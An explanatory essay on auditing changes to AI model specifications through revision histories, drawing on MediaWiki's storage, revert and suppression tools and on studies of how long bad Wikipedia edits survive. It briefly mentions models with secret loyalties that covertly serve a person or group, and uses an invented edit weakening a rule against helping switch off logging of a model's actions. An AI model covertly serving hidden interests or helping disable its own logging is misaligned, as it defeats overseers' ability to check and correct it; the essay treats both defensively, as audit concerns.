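# Revision histories as an audit trail for AI model specifications

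## What an auditor needs to know about a change to a model specification

A model specification is a document in which an AI developer sets out how its models should behave, including what they should refuse, whose instructions take priority, and how candid they should be. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own a constitution. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

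Developers revise model specifications as their models and policies change, and most revisions are routine. But a revision can be as small as one verb, and someone trying to change a model's behavior without permission might start with such an edit.

Wikis such as Wikipedia also let many people change the same text. They keep every earlier version, record which account made each edit, and let editors restore an older version in one step. A developer could keep its specification the same way. But the record might not show an outsider that someone had changed the document without authority, because much of what an auditor would want to know happens outside the document.

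### Specification, prompt, data and weights

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, defines specifications as "documents that describe intended model behaviour". *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from Joe Carlsmith, a principal author of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls its Model Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". All three definitions describe intended behaviour without specifying how the text reaches the model.

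A change to a specification affects the model mostly through training. Chan notes that a specification is usually written for human readers and that the model may have no access to it while answering. The developer uses the text to generate example conversations, decide what behaviour to reward and score the results. McMullan and Frazier argue that an edit therefore affects everything a future model learns. They add that the documents are in plain English, so a legislator's aide could mark one up without consulting a technical expert. They worry about government interference, but an intruder could exploit the same two properties.

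In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Training can lag behind the text, and it can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Claude's Constitution*, that the content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour, but allows that the behaviour may still depart from it. A mismatch between document and model is therefore normal and is not, by itself, evidence of tampering.

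A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before a user's messages each time a deployed model runs. Changing it requires no training, so an edit can affect the model's answers immediately. It also tends to hold operational details, such as which tools the model can use. Outsiders may not know it is there. For example, OpenAI (2025) warned in its Model Spec that developers building on its models might be unaware of the system messages OpenAI inserts.

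A model learns from training data, and training produces its weights, the numbers the model computes with. Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution* that the choice of data may alter a model's outputs. An engineer who swaps a dataset or replaces one file of weights with another can change the model's behaviour without editing the specification.

### Words for records of change

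A revision history stores the successive versions of a document, with the time, the editor's account and a comment for each. A diff is a computer-generated comparison that shows the text added and removed between two versions. The comment is the editor's own summary and can leave changes out. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe several changes to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, including a new section on capabilities and limits, and then mention "a few other small changes and copy edits". An auditor needs a diff to identify those. When the next version came out in October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a diff made and worked from it, as he explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

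Attribution links a recorded change to the account named as making it. That account usually belongs to the person who typed the change, but the record cannot guarantee this. Rollback means restoring an earlier version in one step. A developer can roll back a page, a prompt or a model, and these are different operations.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data changes, even by a comma. ConductAtlas (2026), a little-known site that tracks web pages, lists two versions of OpenAI's Safety Standards page, dated 19 August and 5 September 2026. It gives a hash for each and counts one modified sentence out of fourteen. The different hashes prove that the two copies differ, but they do not show who made the change or who agreed to it, and a tracker with access only to the public page cannot find out.

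Hashes can also protect the history itself. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small logging library in which the hash of each entry covers the entry's content and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later alterations but the log doesn't prevent them. However, someone who controls the whole file can rewrite an entry and recompute the hashes from there on, or delete the last few entries, and the chain will still pass unless the auditor has a copy of a recent hash from elsewhere. For stronger protection,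 the paper suggests digital signatures and anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service.

An audit trail has to contain more than versions. Ojewale and colleagues want an organisation to be able to reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it". Their trail therefore stores each approval as a separate event, with the person who decided, the reason and any conditions, in the same sequence as technical events such as a deployment or a new prompt. If a specification is published, outsiders should also be able to reconstruct its history this way.

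### The seven questions

Applied to a model specification, that reconstruction comes down to seven questions:

1. What text changed, and when?
2. Which person made the change?
3. Who approved it, and under what rule?
4. Is the record complete and unaltered?
5. Did the recorded text govern the running model?
6. What did the change do to the model's behaviour?
7. What did a rollback restore, and what did it leave in place?

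A wiki shows very clearly what text changed, but it only partly identifies who changed it, because it names an account. It is less and less useful for each of the auditor's remaining questions.

An auditor needs to know the approval rule as well as who approved a change, because a signature means little unless the auditor knows whose signature the organisation required. OpenAI states that anyone on its staff may propose a change and that a broad cross-functional group approves the final text. To check a particular edit against this process, an auditor would also need to know who belongs to the group and how many of them must agree.

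An auditor needs to know whether the text governed the running model. Chan suggests that developers might eventually use hardware-signed attestation, a statement signed by the machine's hardware about what it is running, so that outsiders can confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one. This suits a prompt because the machine loads its text. A specification that acts through training isn't loaded when the model runs, so the auditor would have to trace it through datasets and training runs instead.

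### Four kinds of improper change

If an outsider edits the specification with stolen credentials, the revision history records the correct time and diff but the wrong author. The edit looks like routine work by a trusted employee, who may well be the first to notice it because they know they didn't make it.

An insider who skips review uses their own account, so the edit is attributed correctly but has no approval. An auditor can detect this only if the system records approvals, because otherwise no edit has one. Some systems enforce separation of duties, a rule that no one can approve their own change, so the edit would not take effect until a second person approved it. On a plain wiki page, it takes effect as soon as the editor saves it.

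Misuse of real authority is harder to find. An executive whose approval the rules require might sign off a change that serves a private interest, and every field in the record would still be complete and accurate. The change would not count as an unauthorised edit, which is one made without the approval that the organisation's own rules require. At most, a record can preserve the approver's name and stated reason so that someone can challenge them later.

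Lastly, someone may change the model's behaviour through the prompt, the data or the weights without changing the document, as with the 2025 changes to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The specification's history, if there is one, remains accurate but doesn't show the change. Chan raises a related problem with secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular person or group. A developer is unlikely to include such a loyalty in a published specification, so a model could follow the document exactly and still have one.

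### A sentence weakened on Friday

Consider an invented developer that keeps its specification on an internal wiki. On Friday at 18:42 the account *dkessler* saves an edit with the comment "tidy wording". On Monday at 09:10 the account *rmoreau* restores the earlier version. The diff for Friday reads:

```
- The model must not help anyone switch off the logging of its actions.
+ The model should avoid helping anyone switch off the logging of its
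+ actions without a good reason.
```

The auditor can immediately see that a prohibition became a preference with an exception, and that the weaker sentence stood for 62 hours and 28 minutes. Only the diff reveals that the comment was at best careless. It helps here that the wiki keeps every revision. If the developer had saved only the Thursday and Tuesday versions, a comparison would have shown no changes and their hashes would have been identical.

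The record names Kessler's account. Whether Kessler was at the keyboard is a matter for login records and for Kessler.

An auditor is most likely to go wrong about approval, because a diff doesn't show whether a change was approved. Friday's edit looks improper because it weakened a safety rule and came at the end of the week. But the review group may have agreed to the softer wording on Thursday, because the old sentence made the model refuse engineers who were maintaining a test system. In that case, Moreau disagreed with an approved change and undid it on Monday without approval. The diff would look the same in either case, and also if someone had used a stolen account, the approval had been corrupt, or Friday's edit had been an honest mistake that a colleague corrected.

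The auditor also cannot be sure that there were only two edits. An administrator with access to the wiki's database might have deleted a third, from Saturday. A hash chain would expose the deletion if someone outside the company had kept a hash from Sunday.

Whether the weaker sentence governed a running model depends on which programs loaded text from the page over the weekend. If none did, the edit affected no model. If the developer automatically copies the passage into its system prompt, the deployed model may have worked under the weaker rule from Friday evening. It is easy to overlook a third case, in which a scheduled job uses the page as a scoring guide for training examples. The deployed model then behaved as before, and the damage will appear in its successor.

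To learn how the edit affected the model's behaviour, the auditor needs tests. Ideally, these would send the same requests to switch off logging to the model as it ran before, during and after the weekend. General test suites may be too coarse. OpenAI released one in March 2026 that tries to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples, and a suite designed that way could easily miss the effect of one softened sentence. Even a clear result would not prove that the edit was responsible if engineers had changed something else on Saturday. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

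Close reading cannot replace such tests. The October 2026 update to the Model Spec contained a real change of a similar kind, which OpenAI announced in one line of its changelog. The update moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level, where no user can override it, to user level, where users explicitly can. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but reported an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

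Monday's rollback restored one sentence on one page. It did not change any training examples the scheduled job had scored on Saturday, any weights trained on them, or any copies of the text pasted into other prompts. If the job ran, the developer has to find and discard those examples, and may have to go back to weights saved before Friday evening. The page's history now ends with the correct sentence and does not show that any of this work remains to be done.

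## How Wikipedia records, hides and reverses edits

Wikipedia runs on MediaWiki, free software developed in public by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind the encyclopedia. Companies also use MediaWiki for internal pages, so an AI developer could keep its specification on it. Wikipedia is the better place to study the software because strangers edit the encyclopedia every day, and some have reasons to hide what they did.

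In an invented example, an account named *Tarnside* edits the article on a village school on 3 March 2026, adding a sentence that accuses the head teacher of stealing from the school fund. The comment on the edit is "add source". A few minutes later, Tarnside adds the head teacher's home phone number.

### What the software stores

MediaWiki writes one row to its revision table for each edit. Using the field names in MediaWiki's database documentation, the row for the accusation might look like this:

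```
rev_id          1340000417       number of this revision
rev_page        88213            the article
rev_parent_id   1339206655       the revision before it
rev_actor       5520193          points to the name "Tarnside"
rev_timestamp   20260303140731   3 March 2026, 14:07:31
rev_comment_id  90417733         points to "add source"
rev_minor_edit  0                box for minor edits left empty
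rev_deleted     0                nothing hidden
```

The server assigns each revision its number and time. The editor writes the comment and chooses whether to mark the edit as minor, so an auditor should treat both as the editor's claims. Revision numbers run in one sequence across the whole wiki, so a large gap between the numbers of two neighbouring revisions of an article is normal. The parent number links each revision to the one before it.

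MediaWiki's *Manual:text table* describes a separate table that holds the wording of each revision. When a reader asks for a diff between any two versions, the software fetches their stored texts and compares them. Tarnside therefore can't save a misleading diff, even if it writes a misleading comment.

An old version of a page may not show what readers saw at the time. *Help:Page history*, a guide on Mozilla's MediaWiki site, warns that an old version of an article appears with the present versions of its images. The same is true of templates, which are pages whose text MediaWiki inserts into other pages. Someone who opens last year's revision may therefore read sentences that were not there last year. If a developer kept its specification's definition of "harmful request" in a template, an editor could weaken the definition without the change appearing in the specification's own history.

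### Undo, rollback and manual revert

MediaWiki uses "rollback" in a narrower sense than restoring any earlier version in one step. MediaWiki's *Manual:Reverts* distinguishes it from undo and manual revert, and the best choice depends on what has happened to the page since the bad edit. Suppose the history stands like this:

```
r1  Orla       the article as it was
r2  Tarnside   adds the accusation
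r3  Tarnside   adds the phone number
```

Rollback reverses the most recent consecutive edits by the page's last editor. One click saves a new revision, r4, with the same text as r1. Rollback doesn't work on a page that only one account has edited, because there is no other editor's version to return to.

Now suppose an editor called Bek corrects the school's address before anyone notices Tarnside's edits, creating r4. Rollback would remove Bek's correction and leave the accusation in place. Undo still works, because the software finds what changed between r1 and r3 and reverses those changes in the current text. The result, r5, has the right address and neither of Tarnside's sentences, a combination that no earlier revision contained. If later changes overlap too much for this to work, MediaWiki opens an ordinary edit form for the editor to make the changes by hand.

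To revert manually, an editor either opens r1 and saves it again, which would lose Bek's correction, or retypes the old wording. The software can detect a manual revert only by comparing the new text with the most recent revisions, 15 by default. If the text exactly matches one of them, the software tags the edit as a manual revert.

An auditor who searches only by these tags will miss some reverts and reverted edits. If an editor presses undo and then changes a word before saving, the edit gets no undo tag. Restoring a version from 20 revisions ago also gets no tag under the default setting. MediaWiki puts a "reverted" tag on edits that someone has reversed, but on a wiki with patrolling, where trusted users mark edits as checked, that tag may not appear until someone has checked the revert. According to the manual, many edits on some wikis never get that check.

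All three methods add a new revision without erasing earlier ones. That is useful for an audit, but it leaves the head teacher's phone number in r3, which anyone can open.

### Deleting pages and hiding revisions

An administrator, a volunteer with extra rights, can delete the whole article. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, the software then moves the page's revisions from the revision table to an archive table. Administrators can still read and restore them there. Other readers can no longer see the page history, and the edits disappear from each account's public list of contributions. Moving many rows strains the database, so most administrators on Wikimedia's sites can't delete a page with more than 5,000 revisions.

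Deletion also gave administrators a clumsy way to remove single revisions. They deleted the article and then restored everything except r2 and r3. The history then went from r1 to r4 with no visible gap. The deletion log recorded the deletion and the restoration, and r4's parent number still pointed to the missing r3, but readers had to look for these traces to find them.

Revision deletion, which MediaWiki gained in 2009, keeps the revision's database row and changes its visibility field. The code in Debian's *ApiRevisionDelete.php* has separate switches for hiding the text, the comment and the account name, plus a fourth that extends the hiding to administrators. These switches have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively, and the field stores the sum of those turned on. A value of 5 hides the text and account name from the public, and 13 hides them from administrators as well. Hiding something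 from administrators is called suppression and requires a special right, which Wikipedia gives to a small group of users called oversighters.

In either case, the edit stays listed in the history. A reader can see that somebody changed the school's article at 14:07 and that an administrator or oversighter later hid the contents.

### The Oversight tool

Wikipedia's first suppression tool left no such line. *New revision-hiding feature added*, a June 2006 report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, explains why editors wanted the tool. People were inserting administrators' phone numbers and possible libels into pages, often ones with very long histories, such as the administrators' noticeboard. Deleting and restoring such a page was often impossible, so a developer had to remove the revision by hand, and nobody logged those removals.

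The new tool, Oversight, went into use on 28 May 2006. It removed individual revisions so completely that even its users couldn't see them afterwards, and only a developer could restore one. Seventeen people had access: the 14 members of the Arbitration Committee (the elected panel that settles disputes between editors), the founder Jimmy Wales, the developer Brion Vibber and one other trusted volunteer. The software logged every removal, and the public log held 93 when the Signpost went to press. For a few weeks, outsiders could therefore follow removals better than they could when developers made them.

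The log became private in July 2006. There is a reasonable case for this, since an entry that names a page and a time helps anyone with an older copy of Wikipedia find the removed text. But from then on, the page history showed outsiders neither the revision nor a gap, and they could not check the log. If an oversighter had removed an edit merely because it was embarrassing, the public would have had no record of the removal.

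Vibber regarded the tool as a temporary hack. Revision deletion, which leaves the visible placeholder, did not replace it until 2009, and for a time the methods overlapped. In a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, a user counted four ways of removing material and complained that anyone reviewing an editor's conduct could very easily overlook some of the edits.

If an oversighter deletes a whole page and suppresses it in the same action, no entry appears in the public deletion log. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Use suppressed-by-default entries in the deletion log instead of suppression log* proposes a public entry with its details hidden, but the task is still open. One participant saw no reason why other users should know that an oversighter had done anything. Another replied that the fact of oversight activity is not itself private. The second argument is better, at least for a record meant to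 support an audit.

Oversighters can read the private suppression log and so check one another's work. On English Wikipedia, the Arbitration Committee appoints them and can remove them. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) explains that the Ombuds commission, which sits above the individual wikis, investigates complaints about breaches of several key policies on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. Its members are volunteers whom the Foundation appoints. Because the commission works from complaints, someone must first notice a breach, and for a suppressed page that is mostly its author or another oversighter. The Foundation has also tried to make oversighters' accounts harder to steal. Wikimedia (2025) announced that from 20 May oversighters would need two-factor authentication to use their rights.

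### Why a hash for each revision is not enough

The Foundation's database engineers can bypass all of these tools by changing database rows directly, and MediaWiki doesn't record those changes in the page history.

MediaWiki computes a SHA-1 hash of each revision's text. For years it stored the hash in the revision table, where it served mainly for diagnosis and for outside tools, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator. If a disk error damages a stored text, a checking program can detect the damage because the text no longer matches its hash.

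An intruder with write access to the database can replace both a revision's text and its stored hash, so the checking program still reports a match. The next revision doesn't reveal the change either, because it refers to its parent by number, and the number stays the same. A chained log would at least force the intruder to recompute every later hash.

MediaWiki's developers know this. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rethink rev_sha1 field*, one of them asked whether the hash was meant to prove integrity or authenticity. A much shorter checksum would be enough to catch accidental damage. Proving authenticity would require a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into a single value that changes if any record changes, and an algorithm stronger than SHA-1, since researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The column storing the hash also took up about a fifth of a table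 that had reached 206 gigabytes for English Wikipedia. The developers decided to drop the column and derive the revision's hash on request from another hash stored with the content.

A fault found during this work shows how little a page history reveals about the database beneath it. In October 2025 an engineer compared the stored revision hashes with freshly computed ones and found that the hashes kept with the content were empty on the German and Italian editions of Wikivoyage, a travel guide. A developer wrote a script to refill them from the old column and ran it on 27 October. The developer then compared 1,612,372 pairs of hashes for current pages on the German site, and all of them matched. Readers would have noticed neither the fault nor the repair. The repair depended on having a second copy of each hash, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Drop rev_sha1 from revision table in wmf production*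 records that administrators went through the live database servers that December, removing that copy.

All of this was honest maintenance, and the engineers mentioned it in their public work log, but a dishonest engineer could use the same access without logging it.

An outside copy would expose such a person's changes. Wikimedia publishes dumps, large files that contain the text of its wikis, and readers can export the full history of individual pages. Anyone who kept last year's dump can compare it with today's database and find a rewritten revision. This works only for text that was public when the dump was made, and only if someone does the comparison.

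Hidden text is harder to verify from outside, because MediaWiki also withholds a revision's hash once an administrator has hidden its content. Otherwise, a reader who already has r2 and knows roughly where Tarnside put the phone number could find the number by hashing the page with every possibility until the hash matched. Seven unknown digits would take at most ten million attempts, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. A developer that published hashes of a confidential specification would face the same problem wherever the secret part is short enough to guess.

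### Accounts and the people behind them

*Tarnside* is a pseudonym, like most Wikipedia usernames. MediaWiki has an optional field for a user's real name. The username tells a reader which other edits the same account made, and this can be very useful when the account has a record of ten years' careful work.

People can also edit without registering. Wikipedia used to show their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and an outsider could sometimes look up an address and learn that an edit had come from, say, a government office. English Wikipedia ended this practice on 4 November 2025, after more than a thousand other Wikimedia wikis had done so. A logged-out editor now gets a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-82295-62.

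According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, the software places a cookie, a small identifying file, in the editor's browser and credits later edits from that browser to the same account, even if the IP address changes. The cookie expires 90 days after the account's creation. An editor who clears it sooner or switches to another device gets a new account at the next edit. So one person can have several temporary accounts, and two people who use the same library computer can share one. To limit abuse, the software allows at most six new temporary accounts from one address in 24 hours.

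Administrators and some other trusted editors can still see the IP address behind a temporary account, but the site keeps it for only 90 days after each edit. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes the December rules, which restrict the use of these addresses to investigating and acting against vandalism, harassment and similar abuse. The system was still in place in May 2026, when Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced a new message encouraging logged-out editors to register.

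An auditor loses fairly little when IP addresses are hidden, because an address could suggest an organisation or a town but rarely identified a person. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, found that 5% of users' IP addresses accounted for more than half of the web requests they observed worldwide. Many people share each of those busy addresses. The 90-day limit is a more serious problem, because by the fourth month even administrators can no longer look up the address for an investigator.

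Some people deliberately run more than one account, which can be legitimate. Some language editions let users register a second name with administrators before they work on a controversial subject, according to a Wikimedia lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia prepares for increase in threats to US editors from Musk*. Others do it to deceive, and Wikipedia's own data list almost 28,000 such users, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*.

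He also describes a case in which the edit histories could not have shown who was paying for the edits, even if they had identified who typed them. In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had used a contractor for a decade to edit Wikipedia deceptively for its clients. (Portland told *The Guardian* that its policy is to follow every social media platform's guidelines strictly.) Wilmot had human sources, and she told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records provided a "huge body of evidence" that could corroborate them.

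When an account is hijacked, the name on an edit no longer identifies the person who made it. On 5 March 2026, Foundation staff who were reviewing user-written code accidentally set off a malicious script. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, traced the script to a page created on Russian Wikipedia two years earlier, and reported that it seemed to have started in the browser of an employee's account. A script that runs in a logged-in browser edits under that user's name. Automated edits then defaced pages and planted hidden scripts. The script was active for 23 minutes, according to a Foundation statement copied into a forum post in MalwareTips' *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). Engineers stopped all editing for about two hours and restored the pages that the script had deleted. The stored versions worked as a backup,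 but an auditor who trusted the account names would have blamed the wrong people for the edits.

### Wikis that discard old history

Other wiki programs may not keep every version. PmWiki, a small program that stores each page and its history in one file, has two settings that limit how much history it keeps, one by age in days and one by number of versions. When someone edits a page, PmWiki discards history that exceeds both limits. This can hinder an investigation, because a new edit can remove the evidence of an old one.

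An administrator can also open a PmWiki page file in a text editor and cut the history out. The manual describes a way to remove it using only the edit form: copy the text, replace it with the word "delete", save, then paste the text back and save again. The page reads as before, but its earlier history is gone. Wikipedia is also missing some page history from its first years, before it had a policy of keeping it. Before relying on any wiki's history, an auditor should find out which program produced it and how the site's owner has configured it.

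### The seven questions put to MediaWiki

For every revision that is still visible, MediaWiki shows what text changed and when, to the second. For a hidden revision, it usually shows the time but not the text. To find out what changed and when, the auditor also has to read the histories of any templates the page uses.

A Wikipedia revision identifies the account that made a change, but not necessarily the person. A company could identify the person more reliably by tying each account to an employee's login and keeping the login records for years, although this wouldn't help distinguish the employee's edits from those made by a script running in their browser.

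The revision row has no field for who approved an edit or under what rule, because ordinary Wikipedia edits don't need approval. The nearest thing is the mark for a patrolled edit, but it is added after publication, and MediaWiki keeps it in a table of recent changes that it regularly prunes. A developer could add a review step by installing the FlaggedRevs extension, but someone would still have to configure who may review and write down the rule reviewers apply.

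An auditor checking whether the record is complete and unaltered can detect ordinary hiding from placeholders, and may also be able to detect selective restoration from parent numbers. If someone with control of the database alters the record, the auditor can only check it against outside copies. Wikipedia has many of these, but an internal company wiki probably has only the company's own backups, which may be controlled by the same engineers who control the database.

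*Did the recorded text govern the running model?* The equivalent question for an encyclopedia is what readers saw. MediaWiki comes close to recording this, because each page has a pointer to its current revision. It has no pointer from a model to a revision, but a developer could add one with little work by logging the revision number used in every training job and every deployment.

*What did the change do to the model's behaviour?* Nothing in MediaWiki bears on this.

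When a revert is tagged, as a rollback is, the software can identify which revisions it reversed, and a diff confirms the restored wording. Reverting or suppressing an edit on Wikipedia does not change copies on other sites. If another site had copied the school's article at 14:30 on 3 March, that copy would still contain the head teacher's phone number.

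## How long bad edits to Wikipedia go unnoticed

MediaWiki stores an edit such as Tarnside's accusation against the head teacher as soon as the account saves it, but a person or a program still has to detect the problem. On Wikipedia this can take less than a minute or more than ten years.

### Typical vandalism and plausible lies

In June 2009 the sociologist Loren Cobb searched the histories of 100 random English Wikipedia articles for the latest clear case of vandalism in each. He reports in *Study of vandalism survival times* (2009) that 25 of the articles had at least one case. Editors had corrected 23 of these latest cases, in a median time of four minutes. The other two were still in place when he looked, and one had been there for more than two years.

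The mean for the 23 corrected cases is a little over five days, well above the median, because a single edit that lasted 106 days accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total time. Cobb credits the fast corrections to volunteers who watch the list of recent changes. Edits they miss remain until a reader happens to notice them, and some vandals try to get past the volunteers by misspelling an obscure name or moving an event to a believable place. The sample is small, and Cobb may have missed the subtlest cases.

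As a test, the philosopher P. D. Magnus planted small, plausible falsehoods in Wikipedia biographies of philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on Wikipedia* (2008). Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got similar results, although both the site and its community had changed.

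### Hoax articles

A much larger study covers whole articles about things that don't exist. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected every article on English Wikipedia that had gone through the same four steps. A user created it, a trusted volunteer checked it on patrol, an editor flagged it as a hoax, and editors then agreed that it was one and deleted it. There were 21,218 such articles. The researchers measured how long each lasted between patrol and flagging:

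| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Wikipedia hoaxes that are caught are almost always caught in the first hour. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

These percentages make Wikipedia look better at catching hoaxes than it is, because the study could count only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. It also left out false statements inside genuine articles, since Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single sentence as a hoax. An improper edit to a model specification would probably be a changed sentence in an otherwise sound document, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice it.

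Having many readers didn't guarantee detection either. Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to be caught slightly sooner, but 24 of them were viewed more than 10,000 times each before anyone flagged them.

Kumar and colleagues tested how well readers can spot a hoax. They took 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn regular traffic, and paired each with a real article of similar length and appearance. They then asked paid raters to pick the hoax in each pair from the text alone. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program the researchers had trained scored 86% on the same pairs.

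The program did better because it had information the raters lacked. When the researchers limited it to features visible on the page, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. Useful clues, such as whether other articles had mentioned the subject before and what else the author had edited, were elsewhere in Wikipedia's records. About a quarter of the successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles.

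Wikipedia had therefore held good evidence against these hoaxes for years, but nobody had combined it. When the researchers ran their program over Wikipedia's whole revision history, it picked out an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had survived for six years and eleven months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

The age of an account is a good clue for spotting bad edits by strangers. It would be much less useful inside a company, where a dishonest employee, or a thief using an employee's account, would have years of honest edits on record.

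### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped

ClueBot NG is a program that scores new edits to English Wikipedia and reverses those it judges to be vandalism. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the breakdowns as a natural experiment to compare how editors and other programs dealt with bad edits when the bot was running and when it was not.

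During outages of an automated tool that reverses bad edits, the time it took to reverse an edit almost doubled. According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the vast majority of automated reversals came within a minute of the edit, and no other tool took over this early work. People at first reversed a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up.

MediaWiki kept recording edits as usual during the bot's four separate outages. Only the monitoring had changed, and that left bad text in front of readers for longer. The repeated outages make another cause less likely. Editors could still use the complete history afterwards to find and reverse the edits the bot would have caught.

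A page's history doesn't show when its monitor was down, so anyone investigating a bad edit would have to check the monitor's logs for an outage. An intruder who knew about an outage could make an edit during it.

### Ten years of invented Russian history

Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about partly or wholly invented events in Russian history, most of them medieval. She built the articles around real places and people. For example, she gave the real town of Kashin a silver mine that never existed, and described its soil composition and refining methods. Some of her references were also fake, including a Chinese translation of a real 29-volume history of Russia.

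Throughout those years, the page histories recorded the edits under her accounts, and anyone could list them. The attribution may have protected her, because the name *Zhemao* had a good reputation. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University. She used at least four other accounts to make it look as if other people supported her work. One of them had a history going back to 2010, though she controlled it only from 2019. Editors approved one of her articles for "featured" status, and in early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award.

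A reader, the Chinese novelist Yifan, exposed her. He came across the silver mine while researching a book and wanted to know more. He noticed that the matching articles on Russian Wikipedia were much shorter or missing. A citation about medieval mining led to an article about modern, automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to check other references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions didn't exist. In June 2022 he published his findings on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

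Zhemao apologised the same month and admitted that she had no advanced degree and wasn't fluent in Russian. Volunteers used her edit history to review her changes to more than 300 articles. They deleted most of the hoaxes within weeks but were still checking a month later.

Yifan compared the text with something outside it, which the editors hadn't done. They had generally checked that the articles cited sources, and had trusted the writer that the obscure sources supported what she wrote.

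### Retracted papers and machine-written text

Wikipedia editors sometimes take years to act on outside evidence that is already public. When a journal retracts a paper, it formally withdraws the findings, and public databases list the retraction. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. They judged that 71.6% needed repair because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations remained for a median of 3.68 years.

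Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives a median of 228 days before citations were repaired in the physical sciences, the fastest field. Some editors may have known about the problem sooner, because the study counted a repair only when someone removed the citation or put a warning in the article's main text. Citations flagged by a program called RetractionBot tended to get repaired faster. Repairs often took longer when other academics had cited the retracted paper, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. A specification's editors might similarly hesitate to challenge a senior colleague's change.

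AI-written text takes more work to check. Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, describes its experience in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles. In more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, Wiki Education found plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. A reviewer who confirmed only that the source existed would have passed them. About half the organisation's staff spent a month in 2025 reviewing these articles, probably far more time than the editors had spent producing them.

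The organisation now checks participants' edits with the detector and automatically emails participants when the detector flags something. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the organisation treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

Revision histories can also help people identify AI writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists the cues people cite, including misleading edit comments, text added in massive chunks and a marked change in a user's style. Many of the other cues are circular, little more than assertions that the text is obviously AI.

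*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Korean Wikipedia articles created with an AI tool called WikiVault lost substantially more content immediately after creation than comparable articles did. The articles may have been worse, or editors may have checked them more closely. The site has a category for unreviewed WikiVault translations, so editors can find them easily.

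Attribution becomes useful again once someone has found the errors. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes a rule for translators from a group called OKA, some of whom use AI. Editors will block any of these translators who receives four correct warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support. Account names let editors count each translator's warnings, but someone has to read the sources to issue one.

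### Holding an edit until someone has read it

With flagged revisions, the MediaWiki review add-on mentioned earlier, an edit by a new or unregistered user goes into a queue, and most readers continue to see the last approved version. A trusted volunteer then approves the edit, reverses it, or corrects and publishes it.

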